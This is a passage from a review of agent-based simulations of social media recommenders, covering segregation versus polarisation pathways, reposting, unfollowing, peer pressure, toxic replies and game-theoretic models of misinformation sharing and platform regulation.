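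Which pathway a population takes depends mainly on whether agents change their minds faster than they change their contacts. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with two runs in which $q$ is 0.025, so an agent swaps a contact at most about once in 40 rounds. With $\alpha = 0.05$, an agent halves its distance from a fixed group of posts in about 14 rounds, so most agents join a camp before they swap any contacts, and polarisation comes first. With $\alpha = 0.005$, halving the distance takes about 138 rounds, which leaves time for three or four swaps, so the network segregates while opinions are still spread out. Both runs used the random recommender, so neither pathway needs a personalised one.

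When influence and rewiring happened at similar speeds, opinion-based recommendation pushed populations towards segregation first. This fits the model's rules, since an agent that sees posts close to its own opinion has little reason to change its mind, and any new account it follows will also hold a similar opinion. In some scenarios where influence was much stronger than rewiring, the recommender instead made polarisation come first. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to two camps merging abruptly after opinions passed between them through a chain of intermediate agents.

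The order of segregation and polarisation matters to users because an agent can be in an echo chamber long before the population looks polarised. In runs where segregation came first, agents under the opinion-based recommender changed contacts 32% earlier, relative to the length of the run. Zhao and colleagues also counted closed triads, in which A follows B and C, and B follows C. They treated these as the smallest unit of an echo chamber. With the opinion-based recommender, the final number of closed triads differed by 123% between the two pathways and was higher where segregation came first. With the structure-based recommender, the difference was only 17%.

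The opinion-based recommender also reduced the temporary polarisation that many populations went through before reaching agreement. A platform that judged its algorithm by polarisation alone could approve this recommender even though individual users were losing contact with other views.

### Why reposting can turn agreement into division

Without reposting, runs in which segregation came first nearly always ended in consensus. The network sorted itself by opinion, but enough overlap remained between neighbouring agents to bring them together slowly. Once agents could repost, a large share of these runs ended with two or more opinion groups. Reposting made little difference where polarisation came first.

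An original post expresses its author's current opinion, so when the agents in a neighbourhood move together, their posts do too. A repost expresses someone else's opinion, which may differ from the reposter's by up to 0.45, so reposts can pull an agent in several directions at once. In the runs where segregation came first, Zhao and colleagues found that reposting reduced the average change in opinion but greatly increased its variation. They compare the effect to a smooth valley becoming rough ground, where slow-moving agents settle in the nearest small hollow instead of rolling to the bottom.

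Reposts also break up friendships between agents who agree. For example, an agent at 0 may follow one at 0.3, which is within the bound. If the second agent reposts something at 0.6, the first sees a post 0.6 away and may unfollow the second. In runs with segregation first, reposting increased the number of contact changes by 34%. The changes also happened later, when agents would otherwise have had few reasons to unfollow anyone.

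Reposting isn't always divisive. In one example with $\alpha$ and $q$ both at 0.05 and random recommendations, two camps that stayed apart without reposting merged when agents reposted a tenth of the time. Opinions travelled from one camp to the other in steps small enough for each successive agent to accept. In *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization*, Oliveira, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) combined reposting with limited memory and changing contacts, and also found that different posting behaviours could sustain or reverse polarisation. A ban on reposting would therefore be a crude remedy, and should help most where people change their contacts faster than their opinions.

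### Changing the recommender as a discussion develops

Zhao and colleagues propose that platforms change recommenders as a discussion develops. Early on, a platform that wants consensus would use content recommendation, showing varied posts that still fall within users' confidence bounds, and would make reposts less visible. As echo chambers begin to form, it would switch to link recommendation if polarisation is coming first. If segregation is coming first, it would keep content recommendation and encourage reposts, hoping for several groups instead of two hostile ones. Late in the discussion, when the network has stopped changing, it would suggest accounts through shared contacts to create new ties.

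Zhao and colleagues didn't simulate a switch between recommenders. Every run kept one recommender from start to finish, so their proposal is an inference from comparing whole runs. They also acknowledge that they can compute the pathway index only after a simulated society has stopped changing, whereas a platform would need it halfway through.

Link recommendation looks weakest at the late stage. In a network with two camps, if 90% of everyone's contacts belong to their own camp, then 82% of their friends of friends do too. About 18% of recommended links would therefore cross the divide, compared with 10% of existing ties and half of random suggestions. In this model most suggestions that cross the divide would achieve nothing anyway, because an agent follows only authors whose posts fall within 0.45 of its own opinion. Once the two camps are further apart than that, neither will follow the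 other's members. Zhao and colleagues are also pessimistic about breaking up established echo chambers.

### Suggesting people instead of posts

Other models simulate link recommendation alone. In *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026) simulated 100 agents who each hold one of two opinions and have four contacts on average. At each step, a random agent either copies the opinion of one of its contacts or replaces a contact with someone who shares its opinion. The new contact can be anyone in the network in one version of the model, but must be a friend of a friend in the other, as on a platform that suggests "people you may know".

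When agents could choose anyone as a new contact and did so often, the network split into two large camps of about equal size. When they could choose only friends of friends, it split into many small groups and a number of isolated agents. In networks that began with tight clusters of friends, the most common group held only about 8% of the population. Fewer runs ended with one opinion dominant, which Veider and colleagues count as an increase in polarisation. At the start, an agent might have a dozen friends of friends, half of whom agree with it, compared with about 50 like-minded agents in the whole network. As it drops contacts who disagree, it runs out of new candidates.

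The baseline in this comparison assumes that people without a recommender can search a whole population for like-minded people, which hardly anyone can do. Offline friendships also tend to form through mutual friends. The model may therefore overstate what platforms add to ordinary social life.

Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, combined suggestions based on similar opinions with suggestions based on shared contacts. A weight $\rho$ sets how often each kind is used. The opinion-based suggestions use nearly the same formula as Sîrbu and colleagues, with opinion distance raised to the power $-\beta$. Agents accept every suggestion and drop one old contact at random. Their contacts then influence their opinions, with no confidence bound.

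In this model, random suggestions lead everyone to the same extreme position, so any split must come from the recommender. Dantas Franco and colleagues measured polarisation by the standard deviation of opinions. With suggestions based on opinion, the population jumped from consensus to polarisation at a $\beta$ of around 1, where $\beta$ is the strength of the preference for similar users. Suggestions based on shared contacts polarised the population only at higher $\beta$. They also broke the network into more pieces, and opinions leaned towards one side.

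The most useful result is that when the recommender relied heavily on similar opinions, a small weight on shared contacts kept the network connected and favoured moderate opinions. Recommending friends of friends broke the network apart in Veider and colleagues' model, but their agents accept a friend of a friend only if they agree. In the mixed model, a mutual contact is enough even if they disagree. So the effect of "people you may know" recommendations depends partly on whether users turn down people they disagree with.

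### Narrower topics but less similar neighbours

Hu, Wu and colleagues, in *AI Facilitated Isolations?* (2022), separated the filter bubble from the echo chamber and found that recommenders affect them differently. Their simulated users post messages on various topics, and a user influenced by a message then posts on the same topic. The users were connected by real ties between 4,039 Facebook users and, in a second test, 236 Twitter users. One recommender chose messages on topics related to those a user had posted about. Another identified users with similar posting histories. In a third condition, messages spread only between existing contacts.

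Hu and colleagues measured filter bubbles by the entropy of the topics each user received. A user who gets messages on only one topic scores 0, and an even split between two topics scores 0.69. Scores fell in all three conditions, but much faster with a recommender, and fastest with the one that matched similar users. The mix of topics became narrower as the recommender supplied more messages.

Hu and colleagues measured echo chambers by how similar a user's topic preferences were to those of the people whose messages reached that user. This similarity settled at a high level in every condition, so echo chambers formed with or without a recommender. But neighbours were less alike when a recommender was present, and the researchers conclude that recommenders can weaken echo chambers by connecting dissimilar users.

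This result is less reassuring than it sounds. The measure counts people whose messages are recommended as neighbours, so a recommender that brings in a few strangers lowers the average similarity even if a user's own friends stay just as similar. The result also concerns shared interests more than shared opinions, because the simulation defines "preference" as the share of a user's messages on each topic. Two people who post only about abortion count as perfectly alike, even if one wants to ban it and the other doesn't.

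Belkin and Madsen (2025), in *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks*, compared the effects of three algorithm designs on people's positions on an issue. Personalised recommendation increased polarisation by a small but significant amount, even among agents who update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem, as in Madsen's earlier model. Giving users a taste for novelty, which ought to lead them out of their bubbles, made no significant difference. The one-page abstract gives no effect sizes, so readers can't compare the increase with the effects in other models.

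### When the recommender matters

A recommender's effect depends heavily on the starting network. In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2022) found that link recommendation significantly increased echo chambers only if agents already had a considerable tendency to be linked to similar others. If the network already contained echo chambers, the effect was negligible. The results followed the same pattern with a bounded confidence model and with a very different "epistemological" model of how opinions change. This makes sense for an algorithm that extends existing patterns, because a well-mixed network has no such pattern and a fully separated one can't be separated further.

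Starting opinions also matter. Sîrbu and colleagues removed the agents near the middle of the scale to represent a population that a debate had already begun to divide. The population then needed a wider confidence bound to reach consensus, and algorithmic bias meant the bound had to be wider still. This is compatible with the saturation that Cinus and colleagues found, because a gap in the middle still leaves many agents close enough in opinion to influence each other, and the recommender can stop them from meeting.

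Real starting conditions can reverse the effect. *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments* extends the algorithmic-bias model with media outlets and a different confidence bound for each agent. One simulation began with the actual ties and opinions of Italian Twitter users who argued during the Euro 2020 football tournament over players taking the knee in support of Black Lives Matter. In that simulation, algorithmic bias depolarised the discussion. The extended model's rules also differ from the original's, so the network may not fully explain the reversal. Still, results from a fully connected population with evenly spread opinions may not carry over to a real platform.

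People's tolerance also limits the effect of bias. In Sîrbu's basic simulations, bias never changed the final number of groups once the confidence bound exceeded 0.4, although it made agreement take much longer. Population size also matters. At the same strength of bias, 100 agents split more readily than 1,000, probably because a small population has fewer agents with intermediate opinions.

A recommender may also do little once opinions have taken shape. Zhao and colleagues calculated the average pull on an agent at each point of the opinion scale, for a population with random opinions, one near consensus and one split into two camps. The three recommenders gave nearly identical results. Whether agents were pulled together or apart depended mostly on where the other agents already stood. On this account, the recommender mainly influences how opinions develop, by affecting which contacts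 people drop and how early, and it does so mainly while opinions and contacts are changing at similar speeds.

None of these bounded confidence models includes repulsive influence, and Sîrbu and colleagues point out that adding it could reverse the recommender's effect. With repulsion, a recommender that kept opponents apart would prevent some of the encounters that drive them to extremes, and could make consensus easier to reach.

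## How do peer pressure and changing ties alter the outcome?

A recommender controls part of what an agent sees, but contacts also influence the agent. One contact may persuade it, or several who agree may press it to conform. The agent may also drop some contacts, which changes who can persuade or press it next. A man who opposes a new tax that most of his friends favour might be won over by one of them, give in to the group, or unfollow them all. Models reach quite different results depending on which of these responses they allow.

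### Influence and unfollowing together

*Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (Sasahara, Chen and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 agents who each follow four others and read the ten latest posts. The rules are much like those of the later model in *Segregation Before Polarization*. In both models, agents move towards the average of the posts within their confidence bound, here by a fraction $\mu$ of the distance, and replace a disagreeing account with probability $q$. The bound is 0.4 on a scale from -1 to +1, which on average produces two groups.

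Without unfollowing, the network never changes, although influence may split opinions after a long time. Without influence, opinions never change, and unfollowing may take a very long time to separate the network. Echo chambers form about ten times sooner when influence ($\mu$) and unfollowing ($q$) are both above 0.1 than when either is weak. Influence draws opinions into groups, which pushes more posts outside the bound and prompts more unfollowing. Feeds then contain more agreement, which draws the groups tighter.

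Sasahara and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the new account: at random, from accounts whose posts were reposted into the agent's feed, or from a recommender that suggests users who recently posted something within the bound. All three led to similar numbers of opinion groups, but the groups formed more than twice as fast with the recommender. With two equal camps, a random choice is from the opposing camp half the time, so an agent needs two attempts on average to replace a tie permanently. That probably explains much of the difference.

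To test the model, Sasahara and colleagues used retweets about US politics by 18,470 Twitter users before the 2010 midterm elections. The best fit had a bound of 0.65 and an influence strength of 0.015, well below the level at which echo chambers form fastest. If left to run, the model removes every tie across the divide, but some remained on Twitter, so they stopped the simulation when its segregation matched the data. At that point the share of closed triads also matched, and opinion distances had two peaks in both the simulation and the data. This support is modest because the stopping rule guaranteed the match on segregation.

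The team suggests that platforms offer milder options than unfollowing, such as a snooze button, and warn users who are about to drop their only source of a certain kind of information. The team did not simulate either measure.

### When unfollowing changes opinions

In *Modeling algorithmic bias*, Pansanella, Rossetti and Milli added unfollowing to the model by Sîrbu and colleagues, in which agents meet similar partners more often as the bias $\gamma$ grows. The 250 agents hold opinions from 0 to 1 and meet only their contacts. When an agent meets a contact outside its confidence bound, it tries to replace that tie with probability $p_r$. It picks a random agent it has no tie to and makes the switch only if that agent's opinion is within the bound. With a bound of 0.2 and evenly spread opinions, an agent at 0.5 succeeds about 40% of the time, and an agent at 0 about 20%.

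Rewiring barely changed the number of opinion groups, even when agents attempted it after half of their disagreements. On a random network with a bound of 0.2 or 0.3, stronger recommender bias added a group, much as in the original model, whether or not agents could rewire.

Pansanella and colleagues explain this by how fast opinions settle and how fast agents replace contacts. Without bias, opinions settle before agents have replaced many contacts. With strong bias, agents rarely meet anyone they disagree with, so they have few occasions to unfollow. A recommender that hides agents who disagree from each other therefore delays the break-up of the network, but the break-up still comes if the simulation continues. In one run with a bound of 0.2, no bias and $p_r = 0.5$, the network split into three disconnected parts, one with only two agents, and the agents within each part agreed completely.

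In the model by Pansanella and colleagues, rewiring made opinions settle more slowly, and some close-minded populations needed tens of thousands of rounds instead of fewer than a hundred. Sasahara and colleagues found a speed-up, but the results may not conflict because the two teams timed different events. Sasahara and colleagues waited until the network had separated and each part agreed, while Pansanella and colleagues waited until the opinion groups stopped changing.

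Unfollowing has a much larger effect on opinions if agents have no confidence bound. In the voter model by Veider and colleagues, an agent may copy any contact, however much they disagree. If agents only copy and never change their ties, one opinion eventually takes over the whole network. Frequent rewiring splits the network before that can happen, so a minority opinion can survive. Under bounded confidence, agents whose opinions are far apart already don't influence each other, so cutting the tie between them changes little.

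When agents can choose any like-minded agent as a new contact, the split happens abruptly once rewiring passes a threshold. When they can choose only friends of friends, there is no sharp threshold, and even a little rewiring breaks off small groups and single agents. Ties in this model are mutual, so an agent loses a contact whenever someone drops it. An agent with no contacts has no friends of friends and is nobody else's friend of a friend, so it stays alone permanently. In the model by Sasahara and colleagues, every agent always follows the same number of accounts, which may be one reason the method of choosing new ones made so little difference.

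Veider and colleagues also ran versions in which agents sometimes chose a new contact who disagreed with them, but this tolerance did not repair the network. When only a tenth of replacements were of this kind, friend-of-a-friend rewiring already left most agents isolated.

### A recommender that learns from the network

The recommenders in these models follow a fixed formula. A real one learns from users' behaviour, and its suggestions then change that behaviour and the network it learns from. Koley and Digrajkar (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, simulated this loop. Their agents have interests across 30 topics instead of opinions. A neural network learns from past interactions which posts each agent will engage with, and it retrains every five steps. An agent that discovers another follows it with probability

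$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(1 - 2s - e)}$$

where $s$ is the similarity of their interests and $e$ is how much they have already interacted, both at most 1. Two agents with identical interests and no previous contact have a 73% chance of connecting, and two with nothing in common have a 27% chance.

Koley and Digrajkar mainly varied when the recommender starts, switching it on at step 10, 25 or 40 in runs of 50 steps with 100 agents. Transitivity, which measures how often two contacts of the same agent are also connected to each other, was 0.27 with the early start and 0.24 with the late one. Content was also 9% more varied with the late start, and engagement differed by less than 8%. The researchers attribute 58% of the timing effect to ties that agents had formed between clusters before the recommender started and then kept. A much simpler recommender, which ranked posts by similarity alone,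 had almost the same effect.

Another possible explanation is running time, since by step 50 the early recommender has been running for 40 steps and the late one for only 10. Koley and Digrajkar attribute just 15% of the effect to this direct difference, but they report that their measures settle only after about step 80. Longer runs would show whether the gap lasts. The model also can't show a fall in polarisation, because a tightly knit group may contain people with very different political views.

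### A majority that converts dissenters

In their second extension, Pansanella and colleagues added peer pressure. The program picks an agent and a contact as before, then looks for a third agent connected to both. Two of the three count as a majority if their opinions lie within the confidence bound of each other. If the remaining agent's opinion is within the bound of the majority's average, all three agents adopt the average of all three opinions. If it is further away, all three adopt the majority's average. If there is no majority, opinions stay the same, and the original pair may rewire if they disagree.

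Suppose the bound is 0.2 and three friends have opinions of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The first two average 0.35, which is within 0.2 of the third, so all three move to their shared average of 0.4. If the third friend is at 0.9 instead, all three move to 0.35, the average of the first two. This moves the third friend by 0.55 in one step, although neither of the others could have influenced them under the usual rule.

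The rule therefore overrides the confidence bound and, as expected, favours agreement. On the random network without recommender bias, every run reached perfect consensus, even with a bound of 0.2, where the version without peer pressure splits into two groups. With the same bound and strong recommender bias ($\gamma$ of 1.2 or more), the population still split into two opposing groups, though it fragmented much less than without peer pressure.

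On the scale-free network, where a few hubs have very many contacts, the final consensus was sometimes extreme, below 0.2 or above 0.7. The population's mean opinion stays the same when two agents average their opinions, but it shifts when a dissenter jumps to the majority's opinion, so a run of early jumps can carry everyone towards one end of the scale. Counting opinion groups does not distinguish a moderate consensus from an extreme one.

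The evidence for such complete conversion is thin. Pansanella and colleagues cite Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, but Asch's participants answered aloud, and people who go along with a group in public may keep their own view in private.

### Toxic replies that silence dissenters

A majority can also silence dissenters or drive them away. In the 1970s Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a "spiral of silence", in which people who believe they are in the minority stop speaking. Their view then looks rarer, so more of those who share it fall silent. Bainbridge, Ryan and colleagues used this idea in the Pro- and Anti-Science Opinions Model (*Toxic behaviour facilitates echo chamber formation*, 2025), where toxic posts are the punishment that dissenters fear.

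Each of the model's 500 agents holds an opinion between 0 and 1, which is the agent's estimate of the probability that the pro-science side of a controversy is right. The model has no confidence bound. Each of the 200 rounds has five steps.

1. Each agent has a 10% chance of being able to start a discussion, which spreads through contacts who choose to take part.
2. An agent decides whether to support a side. It is more willing if it is convinced and expects friendly responses, and less willing if it expects toxic ones.
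3. If it takes part, it writes either a constructive post for its side or a toxic one against the other.
4. Readers update their opinions by Bayes' theorem, counting only constructive posts. Toxic posts make readers expect more abuse if they support the side under attack.
5. An agent with more contacts than it wants may drop one that attacked its side. An agent with too few may add someone who started a discussion in support of its side.

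The probability that a pro-science agent with opinion $x$ turns toxic is

$$p = \min\{1,\; 2c\,(x - 0.5)(1 - s)\}$$

where $s$ is the share of its contacts who supported its side in that round, and $c$ is its general tendency to be toxic. Anti-science agents follow the mirror image of this rule. With $c = 1$, an agent at 0.9 turns toxic 80% of the time if none of its contacts support its side, 40% if half do, and never if all do. Toxicity is therefore most common where convinced agents meet opposition.

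Bainbridge and colleagues count an agent as part of an echo chamber if its opinion is clearly on one side (above 0.6 or below 0.4) and at least 90% of its contacts lean the same way. By this definition, a population in full agreement also counts as an echo chamber. After 200 rounds, an average of 99.6% of agents were in echo chambers, 62.7% on the pro-science side and 36.9% on the other. The pro-science side had an advantage because agents gave its posts slightly more weight.

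Removing all toxicity weakened echo chambers but did not prevent them, because agents who started with weak convictions still persuaded their neighbours and added like-minded contacts. Without toxicity, echo chambers held at most 85% of agents, compared with more than 98% in each of the 200 original runs. Toxic posts seem mainly to break the last ties between the two sides, which would otherwise have moderated both.

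Halving the tendency to be toxic changed very little. Agents who saw less abuse spoke up more often, which gave their opponents more to attack, and toxicity rose again. Bainbridge and colleagues warn that efforts to suppress toxic posts on real platforms could fail for the same reason. Lowering agents' sensitivity to abuse also had little effect until it fell below 0.5, from a baseline of 1.25. When the researchers made agents enjoy toxic exchanges, disagreement drew more agents into the discussion. If convictions were weak, one side often won over nearly everyone.

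Bainbridge and colleagues then compared the simulations with published charts of the opinions of real users and their contacts. They did this by eye because they couldn't obtain the original data. The simulations matched Facebook data on vaccines very well and Twitter data on abortion moderately well, though many different settings fitted Twitter about equally well. Only the most extreme runs resembled the data from Reddit and Gab.

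Nobody has yet shown that toxic replies push real people into echo chambers, as Bainbridge and colleagues acknowledge. They discuss a 2024 analysis by Avalle and colleagues, who found no consistent relationship between toxicity and activity in online threads. Those figures combine everyone in a thread, so newcomers who enjoy hostile arguments could hide the departure of others. To settle the matter, researchers would have to follow individual users before and after they receive abuse and rule out feed algorithms as the cause of any move into echo chambers.

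### Which results survive a change of network?

The combined effect of influence and unfollowing is the most robust. Sasahara and colleagues repeated their simulation on a sample of 14,818 real Twitter users, some with very many followers, and the population again divided into separate camps. Bainbridge and colleagues' result also held when they replaced their clustered starting network with a regular grid or doubled the number of agents.

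In the simulations by Pansanella and colleagues, the confidence bound and the recommender's bias had their usual effects on both the random and the scale-free network. Peer pressure reduced the number of groups on both. The scale-free network, where agents had about 10 contacts on average compared with 25 on the random network, split at lower levels of bias.

With peer pressure, rewiring made polarisation worse on the random network once $\gamma$ exceeded 0.8, but on the scale-free network it helped the population agree. At a bound of 0.2 and $\gamma$ of 1.6, agents on the scale-free network split into many groups if they couldn't rewire, but always reached consensus if they tried to rewire after at least a fifth of their disagreements. This is probably because peer pressure needs triangles of friends. Two agents in the random network have about 2.5 contacts in common on average. In a random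 network as sparse as the scale-free one, they would have only about 0.4, though the scale-free network's hubs raise that figure. Rewiring may form triangles around agents whom no majority could reach before.

Friend-of-a-friend rewiring broke up all three kinds of network that Veider and colleagues tried, but the size of the pieces varied. The most common group held roughly 18% to 37% of agents on random and scale-free networks, compared with 8% on tightly clustered ones. Agents with more contacts ended up in fewer echo chambers. The timing effect reported by Koley and Digrajkar shrank as the number of agents grew, from 10% with 100 agents to 6% with 5,000 and 5% with 10,000. Three runs were too few to distinguish the 5% effect from chance.

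The effect of a filter bubble depends on how alike an agent's contacts are at the start. In *The power of social networks and social media's filter bubble*, Chueca Del Cerro (2024) simulated 2,500 agents whose opinions ranged from feeling only Spanish (-1) to feeling only Catalan (+1). Every agent has offline contacts and 2,000 also have online contacts, and these ties never change. Agents receive news from the media or their contacts, decide whether to pass it on, and may move towards or away from its position. When an agent's online contacts mostly agree with each other, it passes on news that contradicts their view only a third of the time, which is another version of the spiral of silence.

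Chueca Del Cerro compared mixed networks with networks where over 90% of ties joined agents within 0.5 of each other, and balanced news with a filter bubble that showed online agents items close to their own position first. She measured polarisation with the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality that is 0 when everyone holds the same position. The table gives averages over 100 runs for two sets of starting opinions.

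| Starting network | News | Bell-shaped starting opinions | Opinions from a 2011 Catalan survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Balanced | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Like-minded | Balanced | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Mixed | Filtered | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Like-minded | Filtered | 0.21 | 0.17 |

When opinions start out bell-shaped, the like-minded network adds 0.03 to the polarisation score and the filter adds 0.04, but together they add 0.13. Chueca Del Cerro concludes that both matter for polarisation. However, the starting opinions already score about 0.22 by the standard formula, so even in the most divided case the population as a whole ended no more spread out than it began. Combining the network and the filter only prevented the convergence seen in the other three cases.

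In *The echoes from social media*, Chueca Del Cerro (2026) used a later version of the model that tracks echo chambers directly. She found that filtered news influenced their formation most in networks that began with a diverse mix of contacts. Echo chambers she built into the network at the start did not always last, even with the filter on. A like-minded network therefore isn't a reliable sign that an echo chamber will persist, because agents can still change their opinions when their contacts stay the same.

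## What happens when sharing information is a repeated game?

Most of the agents described so far act without regard to what they gain or lose. An agent reposts at a fixed rate or drops any contact whose view is too distant, and would do the same if the platform started to penalise false posts. Other modellers give agents payoffs, which are numbers for how good or bad each outcome is for the agent, and let them choose or copy the behaviour with the highest payoff. Agents can then change their behaviour when a platform or a regulator changes the incentives. Threshold models of false news, in which an agent adopts a claim once enough of its contacts have, do not include these incentives.

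Users in these models gain from approval, such as likes and reposts, while platforms and news outlets gain from attention. Checking a story takes effort, and a user who shares something false risks a public correction. *The Value of Information Searching against Fake News* (Martins and Pinto, 2020), for example, has each individual weigh the effort of looking for the truth against the benefit. The approach's weakness is that its results depend on the size of the payoffs, which modellers usually choose rather than measure.

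### Checking posts for each other

The following example is an illustration, not a published model. Two users regularly send each other news. To cooperate is to check a story before sharing it, and to defect is to share it unchecked. Each user's payoff depends on what both of them do:

| | The other user checks | The other user doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| A user who checks gets | 3 | 0 |
| A user who doesn't check gets | 5 | 1 |

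The careless user gets 5 when the other one checks, because it receives reliable news and spends no effort. Carelessness gives a higher payoff whatever the other user does, since it earns 5 instead of 3 if the other checks and 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't. If they meet only once, neither checks and both get 1, although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In a repeated game, the same players meet again and can respond to each other's earlier moves. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Anatol Rapoport proposed this strategy, and it became famous by winning the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Under permanent punishment, a harsher strategy, a player cooperates until the other defects once and then never cooperates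 with that player again.

Let $w$ be the probability, after each exchange, that the two users meet again. If both check and both threaten permanent punishment, each expects $3 + 3w + 3w^2 + \dots = 3/(1-w)$. A user who stops checking gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Checking pays at least as well if

$$\frac{3}{1-w} \ge 5 + \frac{w}{1-w}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad w \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

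With a 0.7 chance of meeting again, checking is worth 10 and carelessness about 7.3, so both users check. If a recommender replaces partners 40% of the time, the chance of meeting again falls to 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Checking is then worth 5.2 and carelessness 5.7, so users stop checking. This happens even if the recommender promotes no false stories, because replacing partners makes punishment less likely. With these payoffs, any replacement rate above 29% has the same effect.

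Tit-for-tat breaks down sooner. A user who skips one check gains 2 in that round and loses 3 in the next, when the partner retaliates, before play returns to normal. If $w$ is the chance of meeting again, skipping is worthwhile when $3w$ is less than 2, so tit-for-tat needs $w$ to be at least two thirds. If $w$ starts at 0.7, a recommender that replaces 5% of partners lowers it to 0.665, which is too low. *Tit for Tattling* (2022) explains another weakness. Among tit-for-tat players, someone who always cooperates behaves the same way and does equally well, so unconditional cooperators can spread. Once they are common, a careless user can exploit them without retaliation.

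Groups whose members rarely change therefore keep checking information, but they may also be closed to outsiders. Carelessness can last just as long, because if both users are careless in every round, neither gains by starting to check alone. In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021), a few agents talk to one another repeatedly but can't fully track where the others got their information. An agent may hear its own earlier statement repeated and mistake it for new information, and some agents form echo chambers in which mutual trust grows as their opinions converge.

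The example also assumes that new partners know nothing about a user's past. If they could see a record of each user's accuracy, careless users would lose out with strangers too, and a recommender could introduce new partners without removing the reason to check.

### How few simulations use these strategies

No published filter-bubble simulation appears to combine a recommender with tit-for-tat or permanent punishment. The closest work includes either a recommender or one of these strategies.

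*Information-theoretic models of deception* (Kopp, Korb and Mills, 2018) simulates 50 agents who play the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no recommender. The agents start with seven strategies, including tit-for-tat and always defecting. In each generation, the two lowest scorers die and are replaced by two new agents, who more likely than not have at least one high-scoring parent. Some agents also deceive, which carries a penalty. One kind of deception scrambles the victim's memory of its last three opponents' moves, and another makes past defections look like cooperation.

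Even a small group of deceivers that entered only briefly could push the population towards always defecting. Whether deceivers could establish themselves depended heavily on how much deception reduced their payoff, which suggests that making false accounts or stories harder to produce might help. But agents in this model remember moves and not who made them, so a tit-for-tat player may punish a new opponent for what an earlier one did. The model therefore lacks the prospect of facing the same partner again, which sustains checking in the worked example.

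*The distorting effects of producer strategies* (Stewart, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) models a repeated relationship between a news outlet and its readers. The outlet decides whether each story is true or false based on how readers responded to the last one. Suppose an outlet publishes a false story 10% of the time after a story that a reader ignored and 90% of the time after one the reader engaged with. If the reader engages with 10% of the stories, 18% of them will be false, and if the reader engages with 90%, 82% will be false, whichever kind of story the reader prefers.

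In the simulations, most successful misinformation outlets quickly increased false stories when engagement rose, then returned to true ones to win readers back. Moderately inattentive readers engaged more with false stories even though they preferred true ones. Stewart and colleagues also found this pattern on Facebook. Among headlines from 20 misinformation sites, those that survey participants rated less accurate got more engagement, while among headlines from 20 mainstream sites, those rated more accurate did. The same pattern could arise if readers of misinformation sites judge accuracy differently from the survey participants. The model has no network of users, so it can't show a filter bubble forming.

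### A sharing game that each user plays once

*A Model of Online Misinformation* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2023), the best-known payoff model of filter bubbles, uses a sequential game rather than a repeated one. One article passes through a network, and each user who receives it acts once. The same users never meet twice, so they cannot play tit-for-tat. Acemoglu and colleagues mention repeated interaction only as an extension for future work.

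An article supports either the left or the right and has a known reliability, which determines how likely it is to be true. The platform gives it to one user, who shares it, ignores it or dislikes it. Sharing passes it on to everyone the user is linked to, and they face the same choice. Ignoring pays nothing. Disliking takes effort but is rewarding if the article contains misinformation. The payoff for sharing is

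$$u\,[\text{if true}] \;-\; c\,[\text{if misinformation}] \;+\; \kappa S - dD$$

where $S$ is the number of the user's contacts who share the article in turn, and $D$ is the number who dislike it. The parameter $\kappa$ measures how much the user enjoys approval, and $d$ how much it hurts to be called out. Users estimate the chance that the article is true by Bayes' theorem, so they find it more credible if it fits their politics. In equilibrium, users who find it credible enough share it, those who find it implausible enough dislike it, and those in between ignore it.

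Users have more reason to share an article when others share it, because this raises $S$ and leaves fewer people to add to $D$. In one of the paper's examples, half the users lean left and half lean right. Judged on reliability alone, a right-wing article has a one-third chance of being true. After taking its message into account, right-wing users put the chance at 43% and left-wing users put it at 20%. With the paper's payoffs, a right-wing user who expects no reaction loses 0.14 by sharing the article. If all right-wing users are linked only to each other and all share, approval adds 0.25 and sharing becomes worthwhile. If everyone is linked to everyone, left-wing users' dislikes cancel out the approval, and right-wing users ignore the article.

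The platform in the model chooses the first recipient and all the links to maximise the number of users who share. Separating the two sides limits an article to half the population, but it also removes the critics who would discourage sharing. For articles below a certain reliability, the second effect is larger and the platform builds a filter bubble with no links between the sides. Above that level, it connects everyone. As a result, a user at the far left sees every left-wing article but only the more reliable right-wing ones. The cut-off rises as users become more polarised or articles more divisive, so the platform puts more articles in bubbles.

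Polarisation is a starting condition in this model, and users' political beliefs don't feed back into later choices. The model therefore explains why a divided public would get more filter bubbles but not whether the bubbles divide it further. The result also depends on Acemoglu and colleagues' assumption that users settle on the equilibrium with the most sharing. In the example, if right-wing users expected nobody to share, none would, with or without a filter bubble. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) objects that models of this type treat the algorithm as an abstract policy, so they can't be used to identify which part of a real recommender spreads misinformation or what a platform should change.

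Closed groups protect careless sharing here, which seems to contradict the worked example, where they protect careful checking. The results differ because the partner in the worked example suffers from unchecked news and retaliates, whereas like-minded users in the sharing game welcome an article that suits them and don't punish carelessness. A closed group probably improves accuracy only if its members care more about accuracy than about agreement.

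### Four regulations

Acemoglu and colleagues tested four regulations, judging each by how close users' beliefs end up to the truth rather than by polarisation. The platform can redesign the network in response to each regulation, so several of them can backfire.

Censorship removes a share of misinformation before anyone sees it. Users then trust what remains a little more, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. In the example above, removing up to a quarter of misinformation reduces its spread. Once the share passes a quarter, left-wing users trust the article enough to share it if everyone else does, and the platform connects the two sides. If the regulator removes 30%, the remaining 70% reaches everyone, so misinformation spreads further than it would with no censorship, when all of it reaches half the population. Censorship reduces the spread again only when it removes more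 than half of the misinformation.

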